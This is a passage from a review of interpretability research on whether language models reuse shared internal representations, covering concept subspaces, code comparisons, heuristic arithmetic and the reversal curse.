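The pattern of an inference can also come from the prompt. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1 70B example descriptions, each followed by the word it described, and then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", to which the model should answer "moon". With 24 examples, it answered correctly 88 per cent of the time. From the middle layers onwards, the states for different concepts kept nearly the same arrangement relative to one another, and the researchers identified the subspace that held this arrangement.

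They then corrupted the final description, which made the right word less likely, and restored only the part of the original state that lay in the subspace. In the best layer, this recovered 98 per cent of the lost log-probability, while random subspaces of the same size recovered far less. In the most sensitive layers, removing the subspace lowered the log-probability by more than 1, which corresponds to less than 37 per cent of the original probability. The model could still do the task to some extent, so it probably had other ways of doing it. Removal did less harm when the prompt contained more examples.

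In another experiment, Xu and colleagues used a set of concepts to fit a rotation between the subspaces of two prompts with different examples. They then took the difference between the states for two other concepts in one prompt and added it to a state in the second. The transferred difference changed the answer almost as effectively as one from the same prompt.

A shared subspace of this kind is weaker than a common cause for one family of inferences. It holds most of what distinguishes a very large number of concepts, so restoring it is a little like copying a whole layer. Because a rotation is needed, "moon" may also have different directions in the two prompts. The experiments show that concepts reach the model's later layers in a common format, with considerable overlap between prompts, but they don't show whether those layers process all the concepts in the same way.

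### Comparing "shared" with its rivals

In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a shared code against three alternatives, whereas the studies above looked for something shared and measured how much of it they found. They recorded a model's state before it received the next question, then measured how it would answer many possible questions. This can distinguish states that lead to the same answer to one question but different answers to others. For example, one text may describe a bachelor and another a widower. Both men are unmarried, but the model should give different answers when asked whether each has ever had a wife.

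Researchers tried to predict the answers from the state using four kinds of code. For each kind, they calculated a description length, which counts both the prediction errors and the complexity of the code. They also copied codes from one run into another and measured how often this had the intended effect.

| Kind of code | Description length, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Description length, Llama-3-8B | Successful transplants |
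|---|---|---|---|
| Shared: one code for all questions | 1.292 | 1.187 | 91% |
| Local: a separate code for each kind of question | 1.508 | 1.481 | 72% |
| Mixture: partly shared, partly separate | 1.672 | 1.594 | 65% |
| Distributed: many components, none of them central | 1.981 | 1.863 | 48% |

The shared code had the shortest description in both models, but it was also simpler, with one component compared with six for the local code and sixteen for the distributed code. All four predicted the answers about equally well, and none very closely, with average errors between 0.33 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. The comparison therefore shows that one code is enough to predict the answers this well, but not that the model uses one. The transplants are better evidence of that, as is a further test in which Ma and colleagues blocked the paths identified using the shared code. This removed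 75 per cent of the effect, while blocking similar paths elsewhere removed 15 per cent.

They also checked how often the method finds sharing where there is none, a check missing from most work on this subject. They trained sixteen small transformers with known organisations, four of each kind, and the method identified fourteen correctly. Both mistakes were on local networks, which are the closest to a list. The method classified one of the four as shared and another as a mixture, so it is least reliable in the case that matters most for finding a common factor. Twelve of the sixteen networks had no shared code, so wrongly classifying one as shared gives a false positive rate of 8.3 per cent, above the 5 per cent they had set as acceptable. With only twelve networks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 per cent to 38 per cent.

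### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that several language models, including Llama 3 8B, do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than one general mechanism, even though addition has a short general procedure. Many MLP units each responded to a narrow numerical pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with a particular remainder, and made the matching answers more likely. No single unit solved a whole problem, and the model produced the right answer because many of these units supported it at once.

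Lindsey and colleagues similarly found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the answer, the other used a lookup-table entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9 to find that the answer ends in 5, and combining the two gave 95. The same entry was active in texts that do not look like arithmetic, such as a list of references in which the model had to work out a journal's year from its volume number.

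The entry for 6 and 9 applies to 81 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, those in which the first ends in 6 and the second in 9. It is therefore much broader than a memorised sum but much narrower than a rule for addition. Like the reader with rules for first letters and stored endings, the model has common factors for some patterns, but needs a list of them to cover all of addition. Sutter and colleagues found that removing the supposed carry component hardly affected Llama 3.1 8B's sums, which is easier to understand if many rules contribute to the tens digit.

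These findings are compatible with the intermediate results that Gurnee and colleagues found. In (3 + 4) × 2, several narrow rules could produce the 7, and the next step could still read it from a single direction. Calculations that pass through 7 would then share a state, even if different rules produced it.

### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model can learn who someone's mother is and still often fail to name the mother's child. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79 per cent of cases, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33 per cent. The training text probably mentions these facts more often in one order than in the other, so the researchers also trained models on invented facts, such as that a fictitious person composed a certain piece of music. When they described the composer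 and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

The same models could reverse a fact if the prompt contained it. They therefore had some way to make the inference from text, but it did not work on facts stored in their weights. Similarly, models drew more of the consequences of an edited fact when researchers put the new fact in the prompt.

The account of factual recall in the review of the Jacobian lens helps explain the difference. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", its MLPs use the name as a key to retrieve many facts about him, including "basketball" and "Chicago", before the model has computed which ones it will need. A fact stored under Jordan's name is not automatically available under "basketball". The retrieval is list-like because each person needs a separate entry. But the entries for different players can all activate the same direction for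 basketball, and later components can use that direction regardless of whose name activated it.

### Where reuse appears

A shared direction seems most useful when many components produce a concept and many others use it. The reviewer compares this to well-organised software, whose parts communicate through a standard interface. If only one component produces a concept and only one uses it, a shared direction offers little advantage in training. Grammatical number fits this explanation well, since almost any noun can be the subject of almost any verb. Countries fit too, since a country can be inferred from a flag or a description and then used to infer a capital or a currency.

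Models don't always use a general rule when one exists. They have to store capitals one by one because capitals follow no rule, but they also use many narrow rules for addition, which does follow a general one. If the narrow rules already produce the right answers, replacing them with a single procedure doesn't improve the standard training score. Uncommon constructions can also share a mechanism, as the pseudo-clefts do.

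Reuse may also depend on the type of component. In these experiments, the best candidates for shared processors are attention heads, while the clearest lists are in MLP units. A head might naturally move many kinds of information in the same way, while an MLP, which often stores particular associations, might treat each kind separately. There are too few studies to establish a general pattern, and researchers have usually studied heads and MLPs on different tasks.

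The choice of method also affects what a study can find. Jacobian lenses and subspace swaps act on states, so they can find a shared state even if many separate processors produce it. Studies of single MLP units examine processors, so they can find a list of separate processors even if all of them produce the same state. Researchers would have to apply both kinds of method to the same inferences in the same model before concluding that grammar is shared and arithmetic is not.

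Evidence that larger models share more is mixed. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did, and Xu and colleagues found clearer effects of their common subspace in larger models. But Boguraev and colleagues found no significant overall effect of size on transfer between languages, although their models covered only a narrow range of sizes. In Huang and Wang's experiments, the larger models depended less on the shared country directions, even though swapping those directions generally gave more control over their answers. Larger models may therefore develop both better shared states and more ways to reach an answer without them.
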